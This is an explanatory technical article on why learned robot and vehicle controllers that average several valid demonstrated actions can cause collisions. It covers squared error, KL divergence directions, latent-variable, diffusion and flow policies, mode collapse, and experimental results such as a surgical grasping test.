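# Multimodal predictive uncertainty in learned controllers for safety-critical decisions

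## Why one predicted action can be wrong when several are right

Engineers now build many controllers for robots, vehicles and medical systems by training them on data instead of writing the control rules by hand. A trained controller, called a policy in machine learning, takes in an observation, such as a camera image or a patient's blood pressure, and returns an action, such as a steering angle or a drug dose. Some policies return a probability distribution over actions instead. The simplest way to train a policy is behavioural cloning, in which an expert performs the task many times, a computer records each observation and the action the expert took, and supervised learning fits the policy to those pairs. Behavioural cloning needs no trial and error on the real machine, which is a large part of its appeal where errors can injure people.

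The recordings often contain different actions for the same situation. One driver passes a fallen branch on the left, another on the right, and both pass it safely. In *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (2026), Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues attribute this variety to experts with different styles, choices that are equally good, and factors missing from the policy's observations. A policy that returns a single action has to reduce these different actions to one, and the usual training method does this by averaging them. Christopher Bishop had already pointed out in his 1994 report *Mixture Density Networks* that the average of several correct values need not be correct.

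The action distribution for an observation is the probability distribution of the actions that demonstrators take when they encounter it. A mode is one of several separated clusters of likely actions in that distribution. Datres and colleagues require a gap greater than zero between any two clusters. A distribution with more than one mode is multimodal, which differs from the word's better-known use in AI for systems that take in both text and images. A point prediction is a single output value with no account of the alternatives. For example, a robot arm can often put its hand in the same place with the elbow up or the elbow down, but a point prediction that averages those two sets of joint angles generally puts the hand somewhere else.

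### Why squared error produces the average

A regression policy outputs one action, and its training minimises squared error: the squared difference between the output and the recorded action, averaged over the recordings. Fix one observation. Write A for the demonstrator's action there, m for the mean of A, and c for whatever the policy outputs. Then

E[(A − c)²] = E[(A − m)²] + 2(m − c)·E[A − m] + (m − c)².

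The middle term is zero, because A differs from its own mean by zero on average. That leaves

E[(A − c)²] = Var(A) + (m − c)².

Only the last term depends on the output, and it is zero at c = m. The best output is therefore the mean of the demonstrated actions for that observation (the conditional mean), and the lowest achievable error is their variance. This is true even if nobody ever took an action near m. For actions with several components, the same holds for each component.

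This is a case of a more general result in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024), that the loss function and the permitted kind of answer together determine which answer is best. If the answer must be a single value and the loss is squared error, the best answer is the mean. If the answer is a whole distribution and the loss is the negative log probability of the outcome, the best answer is the model's full predictive distribution. A larger network therefore does not prevent the averaging. Liu's course notes, *Imitation Learning*, distinguish a network's ability to compute complicated features of the observation from its output's ability to represent several actions. Extra layers improve the features but do not change what the output can represent.

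The derivation describes the best function that any network could learn. In practice, a finite network may instead settle on one mode, as Machado and Antonelo (2026) note in *Diffusion-2BC*, a study of simulated driving. An engineer cannot count on this happening or choose which mode it will be.

### A swerve to the left or to the right

Suppose an obstacle blocks the middle of a road, from −1 m to +1 m, and the vehicle is a point. In half of the demonstrations the vehicle swerves to about +2 m, and in the other half to about −2 m. The positions in each group have a standard deviation of 0.2 m. The action distribution is then a Gaussian mixture, here an equally weighted sum of two bell-shaped curves. The nearest edge of the obstacle is five standard deviations from the centre of each group, so the vehicle almost never hits it in the demonstrations.

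Half the recorded actions are +2 and half are −2, so their mean is ½(+2) + ½(−2) = 0. A regression policy trained on these recordings outputs this mean and steers into the middle of the obstacle. This is mode averaging, in which the policy outputs a value that lies between the modes and belongs to none of them.

The variance is 0.2² + 2² = 4.04 square metres, of which 0.04 comes from scatter within each swerve and 4.00 from the distance between the swerves. *Primary-Fine Decoupling for Action Generation in Robotic Imitation* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a split of this kind to justify a two-stage policy, in which the first stage picks a mode and the second predicts only the small variation within it. In a regression policy, the large part stays in the error and distorts the ranking of actions. By the formula above, an output of 0 scores 4.04, while a clean swerve to +2 m scores 4.04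 + 4 = 8.04, so squared error rates the safe action about twice as bad as the collision. More demonstrations don't help, because they only bring the average closer to the collision point at zero. The average of 100 recorded positions typically falls within about 0.2 m of it, and the average of 10,000 within about 0.02 m.

A natural repair is to have the policy report its uncertainty too, by fitting a Gaussian with its own mean and standard deviation. The best fit has mean 0 and standard deviation √4.04, or about 2.01 m. About 38% of draws from it land inside the obstacle. Another 23% or so go wider than 2.4 m, which is further out than nearly every demonstrator and perhaps off the road. Only about 19% fall within 0.4 m of either swerve, where about 95% of the demonstrations lie. If the engineer takes the most probable action instead of a random draw, the result is 0. The reported standard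 deviation indicates that the action is uncertain, but it doesn't show where the safe positions are.

The mean can still cause a collision when the split is uneven. If 70% of demonstrators go to +2 m and 30% to −2 m, the mean is 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 2 = +0.8 m, which is inside the obstacle. In this geometry, the mean stays inside the obstacle until more than three quarters of the demonstrators choose the same side.

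Minimising absolute error instead gives the median. At 70/30 the median is about +1.9 m, which is safe because it lies within the majority's cluster. At 50/50 every position between the two clusters, including the obstacle's, has an expected absolute error of 2.00 m, so the median is practically undetermined and training may end at any of them. Near an even split, a small change in the data also moves the median a long way, from about +1.6 m at 51/49 to about −1.6 m at 49/51. If the share of left and right swerves shifts gradually as the scene changes, the ideal output therefore jumps from one side of the obstacle to the other. A neural network's output usually varies continuously with its input, so it will pass through the obstacle's position on the way.

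*ABC* (Hudson, Durugkar and colleagues, 2022) measured the effect in small simulations. In a task with a single decision, demonstrations clustered at −1 and +1, and behavioural cloning output −0.07. In a second task, an agent started in one corner of a square and had to reach either of two targets without entering a forbidden region in the middle, which ended the attempt. Behavioural cloning earned a reward of 758 when trained on demonstrations of one target and 779 when trained on demonstrations of the other, but only 0.22 when trained on both sets together. The paper's alternative, which replaces squared error with a second network that learns to tell demonstrated actions from generated ones, earned 758 on the combined set. The paper also showed that the mean can fail when there is only one mode. Adding 100 trajectories of random movement to 200 expert ones for a simulated hopping robot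 reduced the reward of behavioural cloning from 631 to 10, because the random actions shifted the mean but not the mode. The alternative still earned 527.

*Learning Navigation from Multimodal Demonstrations with Geometric Candidate Modes* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests policies in a more realistic setting, where they were trained to steer a simulated walking robot among obstacles. An ordinary regression policy collided in 56% of trials with familiar numbers of obstacles and in 80% with unfamiliar numbers, which is consistent with averaging. But a generative policy, which turns random noise into an action so that repeated draws can give different actions, did no better, with 55% and 81%. Peng and colleagues attribute its collisions to switching between options, because the policy makes a fresh draw at every step and can begin a left turn, then continue with a right one. They acknowledge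 that the collision rates fit this explanation but don't prove that switching caused each collision. Their own policy works out the passages between obstacles from geometry, selects one, remembers the selection and then computes an action. It collided in about 3% of trials in both conditions. A controller therefore has to stay with the option it picks, as well as represent the alternatives. Many recent policies try to do this by predicting an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions that the robot executes as a unit.

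A planner that finds several good routes can still average them when it chooses what to execute. *Model Predictive Control via Probabilistic Inference* (Honda, 2025) surveys planners that simulate many candidate control sequences and build a probability distribution over the good ones. Honda notes that in pure control applications, the planner often executes the mean of that distribution. If some good sequences pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, the mean has the same defect as the regression policy.

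### Covering every mode or settling on one

The single Gaussian in the swerve example went wrong partly because of how the fit measured closeness. The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two distributions p and q by averaging the logarithm of their ratio over draws from the first:

KL(p‖q) = E over draws x from p of [log p(x) − log q(x)].

Let p be the demonstrators' action distribution and q the policy's. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them is zero when they are identical, and it is not symmetric. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) gives the standard names, forward divergence for KL(p‖q) and reverse divergence for KL(q‖p). The choice of direction changes the preferred solution when the policy's family of distributions is too limited to match p, but both directions reach zero at q = p when the family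 can reproduce p exactly.

A single Gaussian is too limited for two swerves. Two candidates show what happens at an even split, with divergences in natural-logarithm units:

| Policy's distribution | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Wide: mean 0 m, standard deviation 2.01 m | 1.6 | 18.2 |
| Narrow: mean +2 m, standard deviation 0.2 m | 99.3 | 0.69 |

The forward divergence averages over the demonstrators' actions. Half of these lie near −2 m, where the narrow Gaussian has almost no probability, so each of them adds a very large term. The wide Gaussian avoids such terms by covering both swerves, and the probability it places on the obstacle increases the divergence only slightly. The reverse divergence averages over actions drawn from the policy. Many draws from the wide Gaussian fall where no demonstrator went, and these add very large terms. Leaving out the left swerve adds very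 little to the narrow Gaussian's reverse divergence. Researchers call the forward direction mode-covering and the reverse direction mode-seeking.

The 0.69 in the table is the natural logarithm of 2, an instance of a general result. *CoDMD* (2026), which presents a method for fast video generation, proves that the reverse divergence from one component of a non-overlapping mixture to the whole mixture is minus the logarithm of that component's weight. At a 70/30 split, swerving right therefore has a reverse divergence of 0.36 and swerving left 1.20, so minimizing it selects the more popular side. Mode-seeking in a single Gaussian results from limited capacity, since the curve has only one peak. Mode collapse is the related failure of a model that could represent several modes but produces only one or a few.

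Behavioural cloning normally maximises the likelihood of the demonstrated actions. With unlimited data, this is the same as minimising the forward divergence, a known result that Datres and colleagues restate. Squared error is the special case of a Gaussian with fixed width. Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, argue that imitation should minimise the reverse divergence instead. Their example is a tree that demonstrators pass on the left or the right with equal frequency. A policy that covers both sides often crashes into the tree, whereas a policy that always goes left never goes right but does only what demonstrators have already done safely. They checked the claim by listing every available policy in two toy problems and computing the divergences exactly. In one problem, the expert picks action a or b and never c, and the learner must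 choose between always a, always b, and a random mixture of a, b and c. Minimising the forward divergence selected the mixture, while minimising the reverse divergence selected "always a", except when the mixture contained very little of c. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) also uses the reverse divergence, on the grounds that averaged behaviour can be dangerous.

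Reverse KL is much harder to use than forward KL. Forward KL needs only a sample of demonstrations, while reverse KL needs the probability that a demonstrator would have taken the policy's own action, which is unknown. Ke and colleagues estimate it with an auxiliary network, which gives a lower bound on the divergence and may need exponentially many samples to become accurate. Their larger tests, on simulated walking and reaching robots, used demonstrations with a single mode, so the evidence for multimodal data comes from the toy problems. The labels "mode-covering" for forward KL and "mode-seeking" for reverse KL also don't automatically apply to other kinds of training. In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, according to *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, the reward, the reference model and the strength of the penalty all shape the target distribution,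 and under common settings both directions can favour a target concentrated on few answers.

### Where the spread comes from

Settling on one mode is right for the swerve because the vehicle chooses which way to go. But a model may report a standard deviation of 2 m in a road scene for different reasons, which call for different responses. The spread may reflect several acceptable actions, as when the road is open on both sides and either swerve will work if the vehicle completes it. It may reflect ignorance, if the training data held only three similar scenes and the model is mostly guessing. In that case neither swerve can be trusted, and the vehicle should slow down or call a human. Or the spread may describe someone else's movement, such as that of a pedestrian who will be at −2 m or +2 m in two seconds. The car doesn't control which, so it has to leave room for both. A forecast of 0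 m puts the pedestrian where they will not be, and a mode-seeking forecast keeps only the likelier position, so the car may hit a pedestrian who is at the other one.

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) is the standard introduction to the traditional division of uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty is variation that remains however much data one collects, while epistemic uncertainty is ignorance that more data would remove. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that someone who knew the true distribution exactly would have no epistemic uncertainty, even if that distribution gave several outcomes a real chance. In the example, a million recorded swerves would leave almost no epistemic uncertainty, but the two modes would still be just as far apart.

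Safety monitoring based on ensemble disagreement can miss this failure. Epistemic uncertainty is often estimated by training several models separately for the same task, called an ensemble, and measuring how much their predictions disagree. An ensemble of regression policies trained on those million swerves would agree closely on 0 m, so disagreement would be low even though a collision was certain.

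The two-way division also classes both the open road and the pedestrian as aleatoric, because more recordings of the same kind would not reduce the spread in either case. But the controller may pick a mode only on the open road, where the choice is its own. For a controller, who makes the choice matters at least as much as whether more data would reduce the spread.

Even the boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the model. A coin toss counts as aleatoric, but *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) observes that someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the result better than chance. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) concludes that the distinction reflects a decision about where to stop refining the analysis, not a property of the world. In driving, suppose the demonstrators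 swerved left whenever they saw a cyclist on the right, but the policy's camera does not show the cyclist. The policy's data then contain two modes that both look acceptable, and choosing between them at random is dangerous because only one was safe in each scene. A wider camera view would resolve the ambiguity, but even a million more recordings from the old camera would not.

Researchers have criticized these terms for related reasons. Bickford Smith and colleagues found that different papers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for different mathematical quantities, and that common estimates of the reducible part can be far off when data are limited. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) collects objections to using reducibility to distinguish the two, including that where an uncertainty comes from is a separate question from whether it can be reduced. The terms remain useful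 if one states which data and which observations "more data" refers to.

One remedy is to supply the missing choice as an input, such as a "turn left" command. Another is to change the output so that it represents several actions, using discrete categories, Gaussian mixtures, hidden codes or generative policies. Machado and Antonelo compare most of these methods and find drawbacks to each, such as the need for labelled routes or slow, repeated computation. Ensembles address uncertainty caused by a lack of data. Conformal prediction calibrates a model's scores to produce sets that contain the true answer at a chosen rate, and the rate actually achieved is called the coverage. A safety filter changes the policy's proposed action as little as possible to satisfy stated constraints.

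## A surgical robot that averaged two grasps

During keyhole surgery on the bowel, an assistant often holds part of the small bowel aside so that the surgeon can see, and must avoid gripping a tumour or other delicate tissue. Datres and colleagues used a version of this task to test behavioural cloning on a physical robot. The robot had to grasp and move a segment of bowel inside a model abdomen. It could safely grasp the segment on either side of the middle, but not in the middle itself. The team recorded 90 demonstrations, 45 for each side, and trained several policies on them. Each policy observed the position of the instrument's tip and whether the gripper was open, and predicted a chunk of ten small movements. The robot carried out two of them before the policy predicted again.

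The regression policy gripped the forbidden tissue, which every demonstration had avoided, in all 20 attempts. It averaged the two demonstrated approaches, and their mean runs between the safe places, straight at that tissue. A generative policy that used both sides succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts. Another generative policy lost one of the two modes during training and always approached from the same side, but it still succeeded in 17 of 20, so a policy can do well by committing to one demonstrated approach.

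Twenty attempts are enough to establish this contrast but not to rank the generative policies. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 62% to 97% for 17 successes and from about 75% to nearly 100% for 19. The collapsed policy committed to one side but still gripped the forbidden tissue twice. Another generative policy succeeded only 16 times but never gripped it, so we can miss the errors that matter most in surgery if we look only at success rates.

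Both safe places were always open in this test, so it did not show the main drawback of committing to one. If another instrument had blocked the side that the collapsed policy used, the policy would have had no alternative. Datres and colleagues make the same point about robot arms, where an obstacle or a joint limit can rule out one way of reaching a target and leave another.

### How a hidden code selects an action

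The collapsed policy was a latent-variable policy. A policy of this type has an extra input z, a short list of numbers called a latent code, which can specify what the observation leaves open, such as the side to approach from. In the common version, a conditional variational autoencoder, each training step goes as follows:

1. An encoder network reads the observation s and the demonstrated action chunk a, and outputs the mean and spread of a Gaussian distribution over z.
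2. The computer draws a value of z from that Gaussian.
3. A decoder network computes an action chunk f(z, s) from the code and the observation.
4. The computer adjusts the networks to reduce a loss with two parts:

loss = error between f(z, s) and a + β · KL(encoder's distribution ‖ prior).

The prior, often a standard Gaussian, is a distribution over z that does not depend on the demonstrated action. At deployment there is no demonstrated action to encode, so the policy draws z from the prior and decodes it. If some values of z decode to a left-hand grasp and others to a right-hand one, repeated draws give both.

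The KL term keeps the codes used in training close to those the prior will supply afterwards. Without it, the encoder could put left-hand grasps near z = −50 and right-hand ones near z = +50, where samples from a standard Gaussian almost never fall. But the term also penalises the code for carrying information about the demonstration. If the encoder outputs the prior whatever the demonstrator did, the penalty is zero and the code is useless. The weight β sets how strong the penalty is.

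Datres and colleagues turn this tension into a limit on β. Call C the loss of a policy that ignores its code. That policy pays no penalty, so C is just the error of its best single guess. A policy that minimises the loss cannot do worse than C, and its reconstruction error cannot be negative, so β times its KL term is at most C. The KL term is in turn at least as large as the information that the code carries about the action, which gives

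information in the code ≤ C/β.

Telling modes apart takes a minimum of information. To identify one of two equally likely sides without error, the code must carry ln 2, or 0.69 nats (a nat is the unit of information when logarithms are natural). Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, gives the minimum when some errors are acceptable. For K equally likely modes and an error rate ρ, it is

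b = ln K − H(ρ) − ρ ln(K − 1),

where H(ρ) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability ρ. With two modes and 10% errors, b is 0.37 nats. The policy can reach that accuracy only if β is below C/b.

Datres and colleagues tested the limit in simulated navigation. In a task with two routes, C was 0.459 and the limit on β was 1.25. In a task with four routes, the limit was 0.365. No run above the limit kept the modes apart, but many runs below it failed too. With two routes, success fell from 90% at β = 0.1 to 17% at 0.31 and to zero at 0.62. With four routes, it fell from 94% at β = 0.01 to 73% at 0.02 and to zero at 0.04, about a ninth of the theoretical limit. The limit can therefore only rule settings out. Watching the KL term during training is more useful. If it settles below b, the run cannot reach the chosen accuracy, and the engineer should lower β.

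Lowering β too far also reduces success. In the two-route task, the success rate fell from 97% at β = 0.01 to 77% at β = 0.001. The code still identified the route perfectly at 0.001, so the rate probably fell because samples from the prior no longer matched the codes that the decoder had learned to use.

### The default setting in ACT

*Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (2023) introduced the best-known policy of this type, ACT (Action Chunking with Transformers), for two-armed tasks such as slotting a battery into a remote control. Its default β is 10, which Datres and colleagues conclude probably produces policies with a single mode. However, they did not train ACT, and the effect of a given β depends on the size of the reconstruction error, so their thresholds do not carry over directly to ACT.

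*The Latent That Never Was* (Kang, 2026) reports a reconstruction error of about 0.09 in Kang's trained ACT models, where each nat of information adds 10 to the loss. The C/β inequality therefore limits the code to about 0.009 nats, far less than the 0.69 nats that a two-way choice requires. On ACT's own benchmark, the code did little to help reconstruct the demonstrations at any nonzero β that Kang tried.

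ACT would give a single action chunk per observation even with a smaller β, because at deployment it sets the code z to zero, the mean of the prior, rather than sampling it. The original training command also uses absolute error, so with an uninformative code each number in the chunk tends towards the median of the demonstrated values. Kang notes that nobody may have demonstrated the resulting sequence of medians.

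The 2023 paper had nevertheless presented the encoder as essential. On two simulated tasks with human demonstrations, removing it cut the average success rate from 35% to 2%. Kang could not reproduce that drop. In a first re-run, on images that had gone through lossy video compression, the success rate was 26% with the encoder and 45% without it. In ten pairs of training runs on the original images, the success rate was 3.3 percentage points higher with the encoder (95% confidence interval −7.0 to +13.6). The encoder could still modestly help or hurt, but the original result no longer supports the view that ACT works because its code represents different ways of doing the task.

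### Matching the codes as a group

The KL term compares the prior with each demonstration's code distribution separately. Some latent-variable policies instead compare the prior with the pooled codes of many demonstrations. Left-hand and right-hand grasps can then keep separate clusters of codes, as long as the clusters together resemble the prior. The grasping policy that collapsed to one side used a penalty of this type, called a Sinkhorn divergence, so a penalty that allows separate modes does not ensure that training will keep them separate.

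Pooling also makes the prior harder to match to the decoder. Averaged over the navigation tasks, 72% of the codes from one pooled policy's encoder decoded to valid paths, but only 57% of the codes drawn from its prior did. For the ordinary KL policy, the figures were 65% and 61%. The gap matters because the encoder is absent at deployment, so the policy has to draw its codes from the prior. In a simulated block-pushing task, a Sinkhorn policy with a fixed Gaussian prior reconstructed demonstrations about as well as its variants, but it scored practically zero on a scale from 0 to 1 when it acted on its own. The score rose to 0.75 with a prior that depended on the observation and a penalty that compared codes together with their observations.

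### Moving noise to an action

Diffusion and flow policies do without the encoder. They start with random noise of the same size as an action chunk and change it in steps until it becomes an action. To train a flow policy, the computer draws noise u and a time t between 0 and 1, and mixes the noise with a demonstrated chunk a:

x = (1 − t)u + ta.

The network receives x, t and the observation, and learns to predict the velocity a − u, which points straight from the noise to the action. To act, the policy draws fresh noise and follows the predicted velocities from t = 0 to t = 1. The policy that succeeded in 19 of 20 grasps does this in ten steps.

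A diffusion policy learns from a similar mixture, √ᾱ·a + √(1 − ᾱ)·u, where ᾱ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as the share of noise grows. The network learns to recover the clean action a, or equivalently the noise u. At deployment, the policy starts from pure noise and removes it gradually, over 100 steps in the experiments of Datres and colleagues. In the versions they study, only the starting noise is random, so for a fixed observation the procedure is a function from noise to actions.

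Both kinds of network train with squared error, so they still predict averages, but each average covers only the actions that are plausible given the current mixture x. In the example split evenly between swerves to +2 m and −2 m, when x is nearly pure noise it is compatible with both swerves, and the predicted clean action lies near the middle. As the noise fades, a value of x to the right of centre becomes stronger evidence for the right-hand swerve, and the average moves that way. An ideal flow for this example sends every positive starting value to the right and every negative one to the left.

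The same ability helps when a policy learns from rewards instead of demonstrations. *Diffusion Policy through Conditional Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that, in a test with goals placed symmetrically around the start, a single-Gaussian policy barely moved because opposite goals cancelled out, while a diffusion policy went to several of the goals. The advantage was smaller in tasks with one best action. Generating actions in repeated steps also takes time. In Datres and colleagues' simulated robot tasks, the flow policy produced about 6 action chunks per second, compared with about 34 for regression and about 30 for the ordinary latent-variable policies.

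### Why a continuous policy has to cross the gap

If a regression policy's output changes continuously from one swerve to the other, it passes through the obstacle's position, by the intermediate value theorem. Let f(x) be the lateral position that a deterministic policy outputs for a starting position x. If f is continuous and equals −2 m for one start and +2 m for another, it takes every value in between for some start between those two. Those values include the whole range from −1 m to +1 m, where the obstacle is.

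A steeper function narrows the dangerous range of starting positions. If f changes by at most L metres for each metre of starting position, the range for the 2 m obstacle is at least 2/L metres wide, or one centimetre when L = 200. The range never shrinks to zero while f is continuous. A similar argument applies to actions with several components, because a continuous path from one cluster of actions to a separate cluster has to pass through the space between them.

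*Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zou, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) showed the effect in policies learned by trial and error, with no demonstrations to average. In simulation, the continuous policies steered left from the left side and right from the right side, but went straight near the centre. On a real mobile robot moving at 0.3 m/s, a continuous policy avoided a box when it started from either side but hit it from a central start. The failing starts in simulation spanned less than a centimetre, so randomly chosen test positions would rarely fall among them. Zou and colleagues give this as the reason earlier work had not noticed the problem.

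A continuous policy can avoid the gap by always passing on the same side, as the collapsed grasping policy in effect did, but this makes the route longer from some starts. Zou and colleagues prove that no continuous policy is safe from every start if the possible starts form a ring around the obstacle and the goal is a single region without holes. They propose a policy that can switch abruptly between options. The theorem applies to any continuous policy that gives one action per observation, including ACT with its code fixed at zero and a diffusion policy that always starts from the same noise.

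### The bridge inside a generative policy

Sampling fresh noise does not remove the gap. For a fixed observation, if one starting noise value produces the left swerve and another produces the right, and the map from noise to actions is continuous, then some noise values between them steer into the obstacle. Datres and colleagues call the invalid actions between the modes a bridge. A deterministic policy makes the bad choice every time at a few observations, while a generative policy can make it occasionally at any observation where either swerve would work.

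How often depends on how sharply the map changes. Its Lipschitz constant L is the largest factor by which it stretches the distance between two inputs. Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, proved that reproducing an equal mixture of two Gaussians with standard deviation σ, whose centres are a distance D apart, requires

L ≥ σ · exp(D²/(8σ²)).

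For the swerves, σ is 0.2 m and D is 4 m, so L must be at least 0.2 · e⁵⁰, or about 10²¹ metres per unit of noise. A sampler with many steps can in principle reach such a large number because the stretch factors of its steps multiply. A hundred steps that each stretch distances by a factor of about 1.6 come close to it. In Salmona and colleagues' experiments, diffusion models separated the modes well even though the network they applied at each step was fairly smooth. Policies that decode noise in a single pass, such as latent-variable policies, have to do all the stretching in that pass.

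A controller doesn't need to copy the demonstrators' distribution exactly. That distribution puts almost no probability on the obstacle, and a practical policy could tolerate slightly more. Suppose the draws that miss the obstacle are split evenly between its two sides. The noise values that lead to the obstacle then have a total probability of at least about 0.8/L. With an L of 8, at least about 10% of draws end in a collision, and a rate below 1% requires an L of about 80. Engineers often restrict L to stabilise training or make a network robust to small disturbances, but this may widen the range of noise values that lead to the obstacle or remove a mode.

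Datres and colleagues extend this to many modes. Let Δ be the smallest distance between two modes, and count a mode as represented if the policy gives it a probability above τ. They prove that

number of represented modes ≤ 1 + c(τ) · L/Δ, rounded down,

where c(τ) depends only on the threshold. This bound is very generous. At τ = 1%, c is about 545, so a policy could represent 16 modes with an L/Δ of only 0.03. But the bound leaves open what happens between the modes. Their second result covers that by adding the bridge probability B, which is the chance that a draw belongs to no mode:

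L · B ≥ (number of represented modes − 1) · (Δ/2) · φ(Φ⁻¹(τ)).

Here φ is the standard normal density and Φ⁻¹(τ) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability τ. Representing 16 modes while keeping B to 1% requires an L/Δ of about 20, roughly 700 times what the counting bound alone requires. Two modes require about 1.3, and four require about 4. A policy can therefore reach every mode with a small L/Δ if it is allowed to produce many invalid actions.

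### Sixteen routes

Datres and colleagues built four navigation tasks, each with 1,000 demonstrations on a square map with sides of length 1. Circle has two ways around the obstacles. Sequential has two left-or-right choices in a row, making four routes. Radial has sixteen goals arranged around a common start, with obstacles between neighbouring directions, and Corridor has sixteen passages between a common start and a common end. The policy sees one small picture of the map and predicts the entire 60-step path, with no chance to correct it. An attempt succeeds if the path hits nothing, ends within 0.1 of a valid endpoint and is not suspiciously short.

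The regression policy failed every attempt on all four tasks. Most generative policies succeeded in about 90% or more of attempts on Circle and Sequential. On the two tasks with sixteen routes, they succeeded in 37% to 52% of attempts according to the paper's main text, though its full results include one rate of 34%. Mode coverage on those two tasks was still 94% to 100%, because a route counts as covered once a single successful attempt uses it, even if half of all attempts crash.

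To look for bridges, Datres and colleagues took pairs of noise values that led to different routes and decoded 101 evenly spaced points on the straight line between them. They measured how abruptly the output changed between routes, as an estimate of L, and how much of the line produced invalid paths. The results for the flow policy were:

| Task | Routes | Success, regression | Success, flow policy | Measured L/Δ | Invalid share of the line |
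|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 2 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 7.9 | 0.00 |
| Sequential | 4 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 17.7 | 0.00 |
| Radial | 16 | 0.00 | 0.47 | 2.6 | 0.53 |
| Corridor | 16 | 0.00 | 0.41 | 1.7 | 0.59 |

The main text gives somewhat lower invalid shares for the last two tasks, 0.46 and 0.55, but both sets of figures fit the trade-off. On Circle and Sequential, the flow policy changed sharply between routes and produced almost no invalid outputs in between. On Radial and Corridor, the measured L/Δ was far below the roughly 20 needed for a 1% bridge, and about half of the line was invalid. The diffusion policy behaved similarly.

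Results from four tasks cannot establish that the bridges caused the failures. The measured L is only a lower bound on the true constant, because the search may miss the steepest places. Testing along a straight line through the noise gives little information about how often random draws land on the line's invalid part. The sixteen-route tasks are also harder in other ways. The reported figures imply that neighbouring routes are only about 0.02 apart in Corridor, compared with 0.56 in Circle, so even a small error in drawing the right route can make it hit an obstacle.

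One comparison points to these other difficulties. A latent-variable policy with a finite list of codes has no intermediate codes, so it doesn't have to form a bridge. It had the highest success rate on both sixteen-route tasks, but that rate was only 0.52. Its failures are not conclusive, because it combines codes from two lists at random and some combinations may rarely have occurred in training. It was also unstable, and one of its training runs on Sequential collapsed completely.

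### Diffusion policies that drop a mode

On these navigation tasks the diffusion policy found nearly every route. But in *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe diffusion policies that lost one of two equally common modes in the data. Their main example is Push-T, a simulated task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. They started the block half a turn from the target, so that turning it clockwise or anticlockwise was equally good, and paired every demonstration with its mirror image in each training batch. They then trained ten ordinary diffusion policies from different random seeds and ran each 50 times. On average, a policy took its less common direction in 2.4% of runs, and eight of the ten never took it. The favoured direction differed from seed to seed, so the geometry of the task did not cause the preference.

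The sampling procedure was not the cause either. Zhang and colleagues computed the ideal denoiser for the demonstrations at that starting point, without training a network, and ran it with the same number of steps. It produced both directions about equally often. From 256 starting noises it reached 174 different demonstrated chunks, whereas the trained networks reached 2.6 on average. At the noise level where the two directions begin to separate, moving the input from one mode towards the other changed the trained network's prediction only 6% as much as it changed the ideal denoiser's.

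Zhang and colleagues attribute this weak response to how training pairs actions with noise. Ordinary training pairs them at random, so similar noisy inputs often have targets from different modes, and the network learns their average. The ideal denoiser also averages at high noise levels, but it separates the modes sharply as the noise decreases. If a network learns this separation too weakly, small accidents of training can push every sample toward the same mode.

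Zhang and colleagues change only the pairing and leave the network, the loss and the sampling procedure the same. In each training batch, a standard matching algorithm pairs noise samples with action chunks to minimize the total distance within pairs. Clockwise chunks then tend to get noise from one region and anticlockwise chunks from another, although the algorithm has no labels for the directions. Matching from the beginning slowed learning, so they switch it on once the policy reaches 60% on the task, provided every mode still occurs.

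With matching, the less common direction on Push-T rose to 35% of runs, and the score for covering the target stayed at about 95%. On two other simulated tasks with two modes, the less common mode rose from 3% to 20% and from 4% to 33%, with little or no loss of success. Success fell more on two tasks with four modes, from 100% to 93% on a shoe-placing task and from 87% to 73% on a task that involved rotating a QR code. In both, ordinary training had dropped one mode entirely. Matching restored it, but attempts that used it succeeded only 86% of the time for the shoe and 40% for the QR code. On a real humanoid robot, matching produced an even split between the left and right arms, but success fell from 75% to 60% on one task and from 100% to 90% on another. The humanoid results come from one training run per method, so those drops are uncertain.

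The QR-code result qualifies the case for keeping every mode. A controller that draws at random will sometimes choose an option it performs badly when a better one is available. Recovered modes are most useful when something checks the proposals before the robot acts. Matching may also cause a problem at deployment, where the policy draws noise from an ordinary Gaussian. It leaves the noise in a whole batch unchanged, but the noise paired with a particular observation may no longer follow that distribution.

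Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies*, locate a cause in the recordings. A recorded episode contains one action for each observation, and camera images almost never repeat exactly. The data therefore fit both a demonstrator who has several options everywhere and one who has a single option that changes abruptly from place to place. A large network trained for long enough on little data tends to memorise the single action recorded for each observation.

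They tested this on an artificial task with four valid modes, keeping the dataset at 1,000 examples and varying the number of actions per observation. With one action per observation, the policy produced only one mode for each training observation, even when they drew more samples. With 100 actions for each of ten observations, it used all four modes about equally. The difference disappeared once the dataset grew to 100,000 examples, because the one-action policy then learned from neighbouring observations. This may explain why the navigation policies kept their modes while the Push-T policies lost them. Each navigation task had a fixed map, so the 1,000 demonstrations gave many different paths for nearly the same picture.

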